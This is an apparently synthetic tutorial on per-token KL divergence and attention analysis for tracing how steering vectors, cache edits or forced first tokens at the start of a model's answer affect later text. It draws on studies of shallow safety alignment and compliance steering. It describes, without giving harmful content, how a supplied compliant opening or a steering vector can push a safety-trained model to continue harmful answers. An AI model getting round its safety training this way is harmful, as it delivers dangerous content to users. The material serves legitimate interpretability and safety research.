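# Per-token KL divergence and attention analysis: finding out why an intervention on early tokens changes later text

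## How a change to the first tokens can reach the rest of an answer

Per-token KL divergence and attention analysis are two methods for studying how the start of a language model's answer affects the rest. Researchers use them when a small change near the start, such as adding a vector to the model's internal state at one token or choosing the first word, changes the whole answer. Per-token KL divergence measures how much the model's predictions with and without the change differ at each token. Attention analysis measures how much later tokens attend to the altered position.

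*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a clear example. A user asks for the steps to synthesise isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid, and the experimenters alter the model's internal state only at the last token of the prompt. The model's first word is "Sorry", and the rest of the answer continues as a refusal. The word "Sorry" may have been enough to cause this, since text that opens with an apology tends to go on apologising. Or the altered state may have left information inside the model that kept affecting later tokens. The text of the answer doesn't show which explanation is correct.

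### Generation, attention and the cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program running the model picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence, and has the model predict again from the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks at random, weighted by probability, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge at any token, and each then continues from its own text.

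The model predicts each token at the position before it. If a prompt has 40 tokens, the model computes the first token of its answer at position 40, which holds the last prompt token. The first generated token sits at position 41, where the model computes the second. Several later results depend on this offset.

Every position has a hidden state, a long list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, 12 in that model. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then the output of a small network that works on this position alone. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. An experimenter can also add a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the hidden state to push the output towards some behaviour, such as refusing or sounding polite.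 After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into next-token probabilities.

The attention step consists of several heads working side by side. From the hidden state at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, the head compares that position's query *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every position *j* up to and including the current one, and turns each comparison into a weight:

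*w*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the key. The weights sum to one, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A position's key therefore governs how much attention it gets, and its value governs what it contributes to the output. Suppose three positions have scores (the terms inside the exponential) of 2, 0 and 0. Their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If a change to the first position's key lowers its score to 1, its weight falls to about 0.58. Changing only its value leaves all the weights the same but changes the head's output.

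In attention, a position never reads later positions, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The model stores them in the KV cache and reuses them for every new token, which saves a great deal of computation. The cache is also the only channel through which the internal state at one position can influence the computation at a later one.

### Kinds of early-token intervention

An early-token intervention changes something only at the first few generated positions or at the last positions of the prompt. For interventions that add a vector, *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) gives the addition at position *t* as *m*ₜ·α·*v*, where *v* is the steering direction, α is its strength, and *m*ₜ is either 1 or 0. Setting *m*ₜ to 1 at every position gives full steering, which the paper describes as the standard approach. In an early-token intervention, *m*ₜ is 1 for a handful of positions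 and 0 at every position after them.

The idea that changing the first tokens can affect the rest of an answer is as old as steering vectors for transformers. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to find, for each target sentence, a vector that makes GPT-2 write it. They compared adding the vector at every time step with adding it only at the first. In the sixth layer, adding it only at the first step scored 99.80 on BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is a perfect copy, and adding it at every step scored 100. The gap was wider when they added the vector to all layers at once, with scores of 91.72 and 100. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) looks back on this work and describes adding the vector once, at one layer and the first time step, as sufficient.

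Most later work instead builds the vector by taking the mean hidden state over examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the mean over examples that don't. Zhu and Zhu add such vectors over a short span that begins at the final prompt token. In the 40-token prompt, a vector added at position 40 changes the prediction for the first generated token. A vector added at the first *k* generated positions (41 to 40 + *k*) can't affect that token and acts on the predictions for tokens 2 to *k* + 1. If the behaviour depends on the first word, these are quite different experiments, even though a methods section could describe both as steering the first few tokens.

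Interventions on early tokens also tend to use different strengths from full steering. In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Language Models* (2024), a grid search on Llama 3 8B Instruct selected a coefficient of 20 for a single injection during the prompt and 1 for injection at every generation step. For Mistral 7B, the coefficients were 10 and 0.5. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the strength until most outputs began to break down. Gemma 2B reached that point at 50 with the vector on only the last prompt token, 5 with it on all prompt tokens, and 3 with it on all tokens. Steering every output token didn't fit this pattern, since it also took a strength of 50, though over answers of at most 32 tokens.

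Zhu and Zhu offer a partial explanation. The effect of steered positions on a later token depends on the strength of the vector and on the attention weight those positions get. To match the effect of a vector of strength λ applied at many positions, a vector at one position needs strength λ multiplied by the total attention weight on all of them and divided by the weight on that one. If the chosen position gets a tenth of the total, the vector there has to be ten times as strong. The formula ignores any shift in attention that the vector itself causes. Early-token interventions are therefore often brief but strong, and comparing one with full steering at equal strength would not be very informative.

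An experimenter can also write the first token or tokens of the answer and let the model continue from there, without changing the model's internals. The same technique works in the middle of an answer. For example, Vitenko recounts in *VERS* (2026) that a method called s1 appends "Wait" to control how long a model reasons.

Finally, an intervention can edit the cache once. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) adds fixed vectors to the stored keys and values of one position in every layer after the model has processed the prompt. Generation then runs as usual. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes a variant that edits only the values. To edit the last prompt position, Belitsky and colleagues had to append a neutral token, such as a newline. The model creates a position's cache entry in the same pass that predicts the next token, so without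 the appended token, the edit would come too late to affect the first token of the answer.

### The direct effect, the text route and the cache route

The figures in this version of the refusal example are invented. The prompt has 40 tokens, the model has 32 layers, and the intervention adds a vector at position 40 after layer 16.

Layers 17 to 32 now process an altered hidden state at position 40, which changes the prediction for the first generated token. For example, the probability of "Sorry" might rise from 0.05 to 0.90. This is the direct effect, meaning the change in the prediction made at a position where the intervention is active. A vector at the last prompt position directly affects only the prediction for the first generated token.

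The sampler then draws "Sorry" at position 41. Later predictions would now differ from those of an ordinary answer even if every trace of the vector were erased, because "Sorry" and "First" are likely to be followed by different words. The text route is this influence on later tokens through the words that were sampled because of the intervention. In the invented example, 5% of unsteered runs also open with "Sorry", and those runs get the full effect of this opening word without the vector.

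Meanwhile, layers 17 to 32 have computed the keys and values of position 40 from the altered hidden state. These stay in the cache, and every later token attends to them to some degree. The cache route is the influence on later tokens through altered keys and values at steered positions, with the words held fixed. Belitsky and colleagues describe an added vector as spreading vertically, up through the remaining layers, and horizontally, into future tokens. The horizontal spread can also be indirect. Position 41 attends to position 40 and stores altered keys and values of its own, and position 60 may pick up the change from position 41 without attending to position 40.

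Because the vector was added after layer 16, it doesn't change the cache entries of layers 1 to 16. A vector added after the last layer would change no cache entries, so it could affect later tokens only by changing which words the model generates.

In a free-running answer, the two routes mix. If two candidates for the twelfth word are almost equally likely, an altered cache may change which one the model picks, and the new word can then affect every word after it. The definition of the cache route therefore holds the words fixed, because using identical text in both runs rules out the text route.

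Some interventions use only some of these paths. A forced opening token works only through the text route, because an unmodified model that reads the same words makes the same predictions. A cache edit has no direct effect, because the model had already made its prediction at the edited position. It acts first through the cache route, then also through the text route once the model produces a different word.

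In principle, the cache route can carry a lot of information. Zhu and Zhu prove that for a single attention head, under a condition on its weights and with the surrounding hidden states held fixed, the right vector at an existing token produces exactly the same output as adding another token to the prompt. They don't claim this for a whole model. Subramani and colleagues provide stronger evidence from GPT-2, where they recovered sentences of up to 128 tokens nearly perfectly from a vector at the first time step. GPT-2 would be unlikely to reproduce the rest of an arbitrary sentence from a novel after reading its first ten words, so the information must have come through the cached keys and values rather than the words. However, gradient descent had optimized each of those vectors to encode one particular sentence, and a vector averaged over many examples holds nothing so specific.

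By contrast, Vitenko found little effect through the cache when testing VERS, which shortens the reasoning of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, by adding a vector at paragraph breaks. Vitenko ran 789 finished answers through the model with and without the vector, keeping the words the same. The probability of the token right after a steered break changed by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, which only the cache could affect, the median factor was 1.00. The test covered one small model and added the vector at paragraph breaks throughout the answer, so it doesn't settle what a strong intervention on the first tokens would do. But it does show that a vector can change behaviour a good deal with little effect through the cache.

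### An early intervention and an early effect

An intervention on only the early tokens is easy to confuse with one that acts at every token but has most of its measurable effect near the start. Much of the published evidence comes from interventions of the second kind. Activation steering is usually applied at every token, and Belitsky and colleagues note that it often has to be reapplied at each generation step to work. Comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its original also involve an intervention at every token, because the changed weights act at every position.

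Suppose full steering shifts the first five predictions a great deal and the two-hundredth hardly at all. The vector was still active at token 200 but had little effect on that prediction, perhaps because the preceding text had already determined the next word. This doesn't show that the answer would have been the same if the experimenter had switched the vector off after token 5. If an intervention does stop after token 5, it has no direct effect at token 200, so any shift there on identical words must come through the cache.

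Zhu and Zhu switched the steering vector off after one or five tokens. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control that full steering gave, although full steering was stronger in some cases. The brief steering even affected whether a model wrote its final answer to a maths problem in a box or in plain text, after a stretch of reasoning. These results are good evidence that an early intervention can be enough to change later text, but they don't show how it does so. As Zhu and Zhu note, their experiments do not distinguish between a lasting change in the model's internal state and an effect that the generated words carry forward.

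To tell these apart, an investigator first checks where in the answer the predictions shift and whether later tokens draw on the altered positions. To locate the shift, the investigator runs the same text through the model with and without the intervention and compares the next-token distributions at each position. The investigator then examines the attention weights that later tokens give to the altered positions. The two results may disagree, because a head can give a position a large weight and still take almost nothing from it if the value vector there is close to zero.

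## Computing the divergence at each token

The standard measure of how much two next-token distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same vocabulary, it is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) · ln(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*))

where the sum runs over every token *v*. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, its unit is the nat. Per-token KL divergence applies this formula at one position of a text. One distribution comes from the model with the intervention (the steered model) and the other from the same model without it (the base model), and both have read exactly the same preceding words.

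### The two directions

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the intervention moves most of the probability from "First" to "Sorry".

| Token | Base | Steered | Term in KL(steered‖base) | Term in KL(base‖steered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.218 | −0.139 |
| First | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.208 | 1.664 |
| Here | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.041 | 0.061 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.97 | 1.59 |

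The total is never negative, though single terms can be. KL(steered‖base) weights each token by its probability in the steered model, so nearly all of its 1.97 nats come from "Sorry", which became 16 times as likely. KL(base‖steered) weights each token by its probability in the base model, so most of its 1.59 nats come from "First", which became an eighth as likely. KL(steered‖base) is therefore large when the intervention makes the model write things it would hardly ever have written, and KL(base‖steered) is large when the intervention suppresses what the model would usually have written.

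The two values can differ by much more than this. If the base probability of "Sorry" were only 0.0005 and the probability it lost went to "First", KL(steered‖base) would rise from 1.97 to 5.65 nats, but KL(base‖steered) would rise only from 1.59 to 1.87. For a vector meant to cause a refusal, KL(steered‖base) is usually the more natural choice. Reinforcement learning for language models, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, uses a penalty in the same direction to keep the trained model close to the original. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, this penalizes the trained model for putting probability where the original would not.

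Some researchers avoid the choice by using the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL from each distribution to the midpoint between them. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) used it in *Sparse but Critical* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The JS divergence is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays defined when one distribution gives a token zero probability, which happens if the software cuts off unlikely tokens. But it compresses large shifts. In the three-token example it is 0.36, and lowering the base probability of "Sorry" a hundredfold raises it only to 0.45.

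### Replaying a text with and without the intervention

To measure per-token KL, the investigator first fixes a text, for example a 40-token prompt and a 200-token answer. It's best to store this as token IDs, because tokenizing the text again can split the words differently.

The base model then processes the whole text in a single pass, without sampling. Every position predicts the token after it, so positions 40 to 239 predict the 200 answer tokens. A second pass runs on the same tokens with the vector added only at the layer and position of the original experiment. For each answer token, the investigator computes the KL between the two predictions over the full vocabulary.

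The program can compute the divergence exactly, over the full vocabulary, because the probabilities take up little memory. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens for current models. At 128,000 tokens, 200 predictions come to 25.6 million probabilities, or about 100 megabytes at four bytes each. The program can discard them after computing the 200 KL values.

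The last step is to aggregate the divergences over many prompts. Averaging them at each token position gives a curve of divergence by position, and summing them within an answer gives that answer's total divergence.

With a vector at position 40, the KL at the first answer token measures the direct effect, and the KL at later tokens measures the effect carried through the cache. For a forced opening word, the KL is zero at every position by construction, even if the word completely changed the answer. Measuring the word's effect requires rollouts, in which the model generates the text that follows it.

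### Which text to replay

If the text is an answer from the steered model, the curve covers situations that the steered model gets into. It shows where the base model would probably have continued differently, given the same answer so far. The Qwen team replayed answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning because they wanted to know how the base model would have to change to produce them.

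If the text is an unsteered answer, the curve shows where the intervention steers the model away from what it would ordinarily have written. In the three-token example, the ordinary answer opens with "First", which the steered model writes only one time in ten, so from the second token on, the replay tests the steered model on text it would rarely have produced.

The same change in the cache can therefore produce quite different KL values on the two texts. Suppose the altered cache entries push the model towards refusal throughout the answer. After "Sorry, I can't", both models already assign a high probability to a refusal, so the KL may be close to zero. In the middle of a helpful list of steps, the same entries may make the steered model much more likely to break off. High KL on unsteered text would be good evidence that the cache can influence later predictions, but it wouldn't show that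 the cache contributes much to the refusals the steered model writes.

Text from a third source, such as a human author or another model, is useful for comparing several vectors because each is tested on the same words. But the text may be improbable under both the steered and the base model, in which case the curve measures divergence in predictions that rarely matter in practice. It seems best to report curves for steered and unsteered answers separately and never pool them.

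### From single tokens to the whole answer

Per-token KL has an exact relation to the divergence between whole answers. Write *y* for an answer, *y*ₜ for its token *t*, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ for everything before that token. A model's probability for the answer is the product of its probabilities for each token given the preceding ones. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)) = Σₜ ln(*P*(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎) / *Q*(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎))

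Now average both sides over answers drawn from *P*. The left side becomes the KL between the two distributions over whole answers. On the right, take one token at a time and hold the preceding text fixed. Averaging over the next token gives the per-token KL for that preceding text, and the remaining average runs over preceding texts that *P* generates:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σₜ E₍*y*₍<ₜ₎ from *P*₎ [ KL(*P*(· | *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ *Q*(· | *y*₍<ₜ₎)) ]

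By the chain rule for KL, the sequence KL, KL(*P* ‖ *Q*), is the sum of the expected per-token KLs, with the preceding text sampled from *P*. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule with the steered model as *P* and the base model as *Q*.

A per-token curve can miss an effect of steering, as in this example of a two-token answer. The first token is A or B. The base model picks A with probability 0.9, and the steered model picks it with probability 0.1. The second token is "yes" or "no", and both models give "yes" a probability of 0.95 after A and 0.05 after B.

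At the first token, the KL is 0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9, or 1.76 nats, in either direction. At the second token it is exactly zero, whichever token came first. By the chain rule, the sequence KL is 1.76 nats, and all of it comes from the first token.

Yet the overall probability that the second token is "yes" falls from 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 in the base model to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14 in the steered model. If we ignore the first token, the KL between the two models' distributions over "yes" and "no" is 1.31 nats.

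A later KL of zero means that the intervention no longer affects the prediction once both models have read the same words. The intervention can still change later text by changing earlier tokens, but the replay removes that route by fixing the text. In this example, the first token alone decides what happens, so the curve should fall to zero after one token.

A real model would show the same pattern if a vector were added after the last layer, because this leaves the cache unchanged. Entesari and colleagues add their vectors at that point, but at every generated position. If only the first token's vector were kept, the KL at every later token would be zero on any text, even if the sampled answers differed greatly. Their derivation also separates a vector's effect on the current token from its effect on later divergences through the words already generated.

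### Why one text does not give the sequence KL

Suppose one number changes in the two-token example, so that after A the steered model gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.95. The models still agree after B. KL(steered‖base) at the second token is then 0.83 nats on a text that begins with A and zero on a text that begins with B.

The steered model writes A a tenth of the time, so the second term of the chain rule is 0.1 × 0.83, or 0.08 nats, and the sequence KL is 1.84 nats. No single replay gives this total, because a text that begins with A gives 2.59 nats and one that begins with B gives 1.76.

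Averaging over more texts helps only if they come from the right model. Over many steered answers, the average approaches 1.84 nats. Over many unsteered answers, nine in ten of which begin with A, it approaches 2.51 nats. With unsteered answers, the investigator should use KL(base‖steered), whose terms average over the base model's texts and total 2.20 nats in this example.

Replaying one fixed text measures how the intervention changes the predictions along that text, which is often what an investigator wants to know. It doesn't estimate how far apart the two models' answers are.

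### Common errors

**Single-sample estimates.** Training programs often skip the sum over the vocabulary and score only the sampled token, using ln(*P*/*Q*). In the three-token example, with tokens sampled from the steered model, "Sorry" scores 2.77, "Here" −0.41 and "First" −2.08. The average is correct at 1.97, but a fifth of the samples have negative scores. A common alternative, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds *Q*/*P* − 1 to each score so that none can be negative. "Sorry" then scores 1.84, "Here" 0.09 and "First" 4.92, even though the intervention made "First" less likely.

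Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared these estimators on a GPT-2 model before and after they trained it to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and sampled 4,000 answers for each. With one answer per estimate, the plain sampled-token method gave 6.76 nats (standard deviation 0.16), Schulman's version gave 6.28 (2.54), and computing the exact KL at every position of the sampled answer gave 6.76 (0.11). They also prove that this last method is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than the plain one. A replay over the full vocabulary already computes the exact KL at each position, so there is little reason to use a single-sample estimate here.

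Single-sample estimates also depend on where the text came from. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, its version of Schulman's estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the first distribution. On tokens from any other source, the estimate approximates neither direction of the KL.

**Top-*k* probabilities.** Inference software often returns only the most probable tokens, perhaps 20 of them. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to one and computing the KL from those can badly underestimate the full KL. Khanbayov and Kurban give an example with a twelve-token vocabulary, in which two distributions agree on the relative probabilities of the top four tokens, but the other eight have a total probability of 0.20 in one and 0.60 in the other. The KL computed from the rescaled top four is exactly zero, while the full KL is 0.335 nats. Their paper is about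 training small models to imitate large ones, but the same arithmetic applies to steering.

A better method keeps the original probabilities and puts all the missing tokens into one extra category. This recovers the whole 0.335 nats in this example and gives a lower bound in general. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) derives the same bound by splitting the KL into three parts: the difference in the total probability of the retained tokens, the differences among them, and the differences among the rest. None of these can be negative, so dropping the last part can only lower the result. The extra category has to contain the same tokens for both models. If the vector lifts "Sorry" from rank 500 to rank 1, the base model's top 20 won't include it, so "Sorry" has to go into the extra category for both models, and the result can miss much of the shift.

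**A few tokens can account for most of the mean.** Suppose one token in a 200-token answer has a KL of 4 nats and the other 199 have 0.005 each. The mean is 0.025, five times the value at almost every position. Real comparisons can be this uneven. The Qwen team found divergence near zero at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. They therefore plotted the median and percentile bands along with the mean, which makes sense for steering too.

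The tokens with the highest KL aren't necessarily the important ones. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) replayed one model's answers through two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and approximated the KL from the top 20 tokens. They divided it by the sum of the two distributions' entropies, which measure how spread out each distribution is, to find positions where the models' predictions differed rather than positions where both were uncertain. They then sampled 20 short continuations from each model at the highest-scoring positions. Most of the differences were in formatting, which can produce a very high KL without changing the answer's content. At one position, for example, every continuation from one version opened an equation with two dollar signs and every continuation from the other used one.

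The mean KL can rise with token position even when it stays constant within every answer, because short answers drop out of the average. Suppose half the answers are refusals that end at token 60, with a KL of 0.02 throughout, and half are full answers of 400 tokens, with a KL of 0.30. The mean is 0.16 up to token 60 and 0.30 after it. Plotting the number of remaining answers under the curve shows where answers drop out, and averaging only over answers that reach a given length avoids the problem up to that length.

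Which average to use also depends on its purpose. In the chain rule as Amini and colleagues set it up, a finished answer stays finished with probability 1 under both models, so it contributes zero at every later position. If these were steered answers and the values were KL(steered‖base), we would compute the sequence KL using the average over all answers, including finished ones, which is 0.15 nats at token 100 rather than 0.30.

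Some researchers, including the Qwen team, divide each token's position by the length of the answer so that short and long answers line up. This is a poor choice for early-token interventions because it blurs the start of the curve, which matters most. For example, the 5% mark is token 3 of a 60-token refusal but token 20 of a 400-token answer.

**Steering the wrong position.** If the replay code adds the vector at position 41 instead of 40, the KL at the first answer token is zero and the shift seems to begin at the second. This mistake is easy to make because the first pass contains only the prompt during generation, but the whole text during replay. Code that adds the vector to the last position of the first pass therefore changes the end of the prompt during generation and the end of the answer during replay.

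The KL around the first steered position gives a simple check on the computation. No position depends on later ones, so the KL must be zero, apart from rounding error, for every prediction made before the first steered position. At that position, it should usually be clearly above zero.

### A repeated unsteered run

Two runs of the same model on the same text don't always give identical probabilities. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on details such as how many texts the hardware processes together (the batch size). The main conclusion of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025), which Willison quotes on his blog, is that outputs from hosted models vary mostly because the batch size varies with the load on the server.

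*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much rounding can change a prediction. In one run in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same preceding text, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model picked "have". The KL between the two predictions, calculated from the published probabilities, is about 0.002 nats. Yuan, Li and colleagues chose this position because the answers diverged there, so it isn't typical. Still, a steered curve that hovers around 0.001 nats at late tokens may reflect only rounding.

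The control replays the same text twice without the vector and computes the KL divergence between the two runs at each token. This gives the noise level at each position, and the steered curve has to be clearly above it to count as an effect. If the two unsteered runs use identical settings, they may match exactly and understate the noise, so the repeat should vary whatever else differs between the steered and unsteered runs, such as the batch size or the GPU.

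More precise arithmetic also reduces rounding noise. Yuan and colleagues tested four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always picking the most probable token. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. The differences grew because a changed word altered everything after it. In a replay the words are fixed, so rounding adds noise to the curve but doesn't build up through the text. Rounding errors can build up in rollouts, so the control there is a second set of unsteered rollouts.

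### A random vector of equal norm

Adding a large vector to a hidden state may disturb the predictions whatever the vector's direction. To find out how much of the KL is specific to the steering vector, the investigator replaces it with a random vector of the same length (norm) at the same layer and position. If *v* is the steering vector and *r* is a vector of random numbers, the control is *r* · ‖*v*‖ / ‖*r*‖. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same rescaling to give a modified steering vector the original's length at each layer. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) includes randomly sampled vectors at two strengths as one of its baselines.

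Vectors of equal norm can have different effects on the output. Entesari and colleagues show that when a small vector is added just before the output probabilities, the KL is about half the variance of the changes it makes to the tokens' logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities), weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the three-token example, raising the logit of "Sorry" by 0.2 gives a KL of about 0.001 nats, and doing the same for "First" gives about 0.003. Raising all three logits by 0.2 gives zero, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Since the KL from a random vector depends on its direction, the investigator should draw many random vectors and report the range.

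If the steering vector produces a KL of 2 nats at the first token and the random vectors produce 0.05, the direction clearly matters. The comparison is less clear at later tokens, because a vector that shifts the first prediction more might shift the later ones more simply by having a larger effect overall. A fairer test there is to scale the random vectors until they produce the same KL as the steering vector at the first token, then compare the KL at later tokens. Matching the first-token KL may require random vectors so large that they break the model's output, in which case this comparison isn't informative either. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) takes a related approach to setting a vector's strength, deriving a bound on the KL as a function of strength so that the strength can be chosen from a limit on the shift in the output.

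### KL and the change in the actual token's probability

A simpler measure is the change in the log-probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. It needs only one number from each run. Unlike the KL, which is never negative, its sign shows whether the intervention made that token more or less likely.

The KL divergence can be large when the log-probability of the actual next token doesn't change, and small when it changes a lot. Suppose the next token in the text has a probability of 0.10 with and without the vector, but two other candidates swap probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05. The log-probability of the actual token doesn't change, but the KL is 2.27 nats. A model generating its own text would probably write something different here with the vector than without it. If the actual token's probability instead rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001, its log-probability rises by 2.3,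 but the KL can be as low as 0.00014 nats because almost nothing else changed.

Vitenko found little effect through the cache, based on the median of this simpler measure. A median can show no change even if a tenth of the tokens shift a lot, and a token's probability can stay the same while those of the alternatives change. The finding is still good evidence that most later predictions barely changed, but computing the full-vocabulary KL at each position and reporting its upper percentiles would better detect a few strong effects.

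The log-probability change is the better measure when the question is about one particular text. Its sum over an answer shows how much more likely the intervention made that exact sequence of words. If the sum for a refusal is 3, the steered model is about 20 times as likely as the base model to write it. The positions of the largest changes show whether the increase came from the opening word or later ones.

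## Reading how the divergence changes along an answer

A curve of per-token KL by position often starts high and falls within a few tokens. The intervention may matter only at the start of the answer, but other explanations also fit this curve. Which of them are plausible depends partly on the text that the investigator replayed.

### The first curves

The method comes from research on safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared safety-trained chat models, position by position, with the pretrained models they were built from. The safety training is the intervention here, and the pretrained model is the base. They used the Gemma and Llama-2 families, whose safety training, they explain in the 2024 preprint, came closest to that of commercial frontier models. The KL divergence was high at the first few tokens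 and fell quickly after them. They called this shallow safety alignment, meaning that the training had mainly changed how an answer begins.

The meaning of the fall in KL depends on the text. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), which later adapted the method, identifies the original text as HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests with harmful answers. At token 50, both models are therefore predicting what follows 49 tokens of an answer that complies. A low KL at that point means that the safety-trained model predicts much the same next token as a model with no safety training, so it would probably continue the harmful answer. This is a weakness because an attacker may be able to supply the opening.

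On a refusal, a low KL at token 50 would mean much less, because almost any model expects a refusal to continue.

The choice of text doesn't affect the first point on the curve, because the model has read only the prompt when it predicts the first answer token. The KL at that token depends on the prompt and the intervention, while how fast the curve falls afterward also depends on the text.

Later research mostly agrees with the original finding for standard safety training, but the pattern isn't inevitable. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also describe later positions as barely changed from the base model, and look for the cause in the training dynamics. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different training procedure affects tokens further into the answer. The paper measures how strongly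 training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers, averaged over 200 answers up to position 128. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the new procedure.

Suppression differs from KL because it covers only the tokens in the unsafe answer. It may be more useful for safety because it shows whether those tokens became more or less likely. KL doesn't show this, and a high value in the middle of a harmful answer could come from a formatting preference, such as one for bullet points.

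### Steering that stays on

Xiong and colleagues applied the method to steering. They tested two vectors built from harmless examples, one that makes a model more compliant and one that makes it write in JSON, a structured data format. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 answer the 400 harmful questions in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and kept the 125 answers that a classifier judged harmful. They then replayed these answers through two other models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, with and without steering.

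For both vectors, the KL was largest at the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. The peak was more pronounced on the harmful requests than on harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

The steering stayed on throughout the answer, so the fall in divergence can't come from switching it off. But when an intervention affects only early tokens, divergence is almost certain to drop somewhat once the direct effect ends.

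To explain the early peak, Xiong and colleagues split the probability of an answer into two factors:

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(first *k* tokens | *x*) · *P*(remaining tokens | *x*, first *k* tokens)

They call the first factor the refusal gate and the second autoregressive inertia. On their account, steering makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, and the model then continues in line with whatever opening it wrote.

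This is plausible, but the KL measurement doesn't test it. The factorization holds for any model and any *k*, so it can't count as evidence. Mistral had generated the whole answer before the replay began, so steering couldn't change the opening or any later text that depends on it.

The same curve could appear even if the opening had no effect on the rest of the answer. Suppose that Llama, steered or not, has a 50% chance of breaking off a harmful answer at token 30 with "However, I can't". The KL at token 30 would be close to zero because the steered and unsteered models agree, but a compliant opening would often be followed by a refusal. To find out whether the opening affects the rest, we have to let the model write the rest itself.

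If the KL at token 100 is near zero, a large cache effect on this text is unlikely, since it would have to cancel the vector's direct effect almost exactly. But this text already complies, so the compliance vector may change little, either directly or through the cache. Replaying refusals would be a harder test, because it would show whether the steered model tends to abandon a refusal halfway through.

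### An early peak and a sustained divergence

The early peak also appears in training unrelated to safety. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 3 model before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Using 1,000 instructions from two general-purpose collections, they computed KL(trained‖reference) at each token of the generated answers, with the model before DPO as the reference. The divergence was high at the early tokens and fell considerably as the answer went on.

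They estimated each KL from 1,000 sampled tokens instead of summing over the vocabulary. In the three-token example with "Sorry", "First" and "Here", that many samples would give a standard error of about 0.05 nats. Averaging over 1,000 instructions reduces the error further, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the shape of the curve.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the signal separating better answers from worse ones is mostly near the start. The curve alone doesn't establish this, because even where the KL is low, the trained model's text may be better as a result of its earlier tokens.

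*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models safer, rewarding them for assessing whether a request was malicious in the chain of reasoning they write before their answer. They then computed KL(aligned‖base) at each position and found that it stayed high along the response on safety data but low on general data.

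So the measure doesn't necessarily produce an early peak, and late tokens don't always become so predictable that the KL has to fall. The difference between these two results has no single obvious cause, because the models, the training and the texts all differ. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens of analysis before it refuses, and the training in *SAVeR²* rewarded a particular kind of analysis throughout, so the divergence is unlikely to be limited to the first five tokens.

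The contrast within *SAVeR²* is cleaner. It makes the same kind of comparison, aligned model against base model, on two kinds of data, and the curves look completely different. So it makes little sense to call an intervention shallow or deep without saying which kind of text the divergence was measured on.

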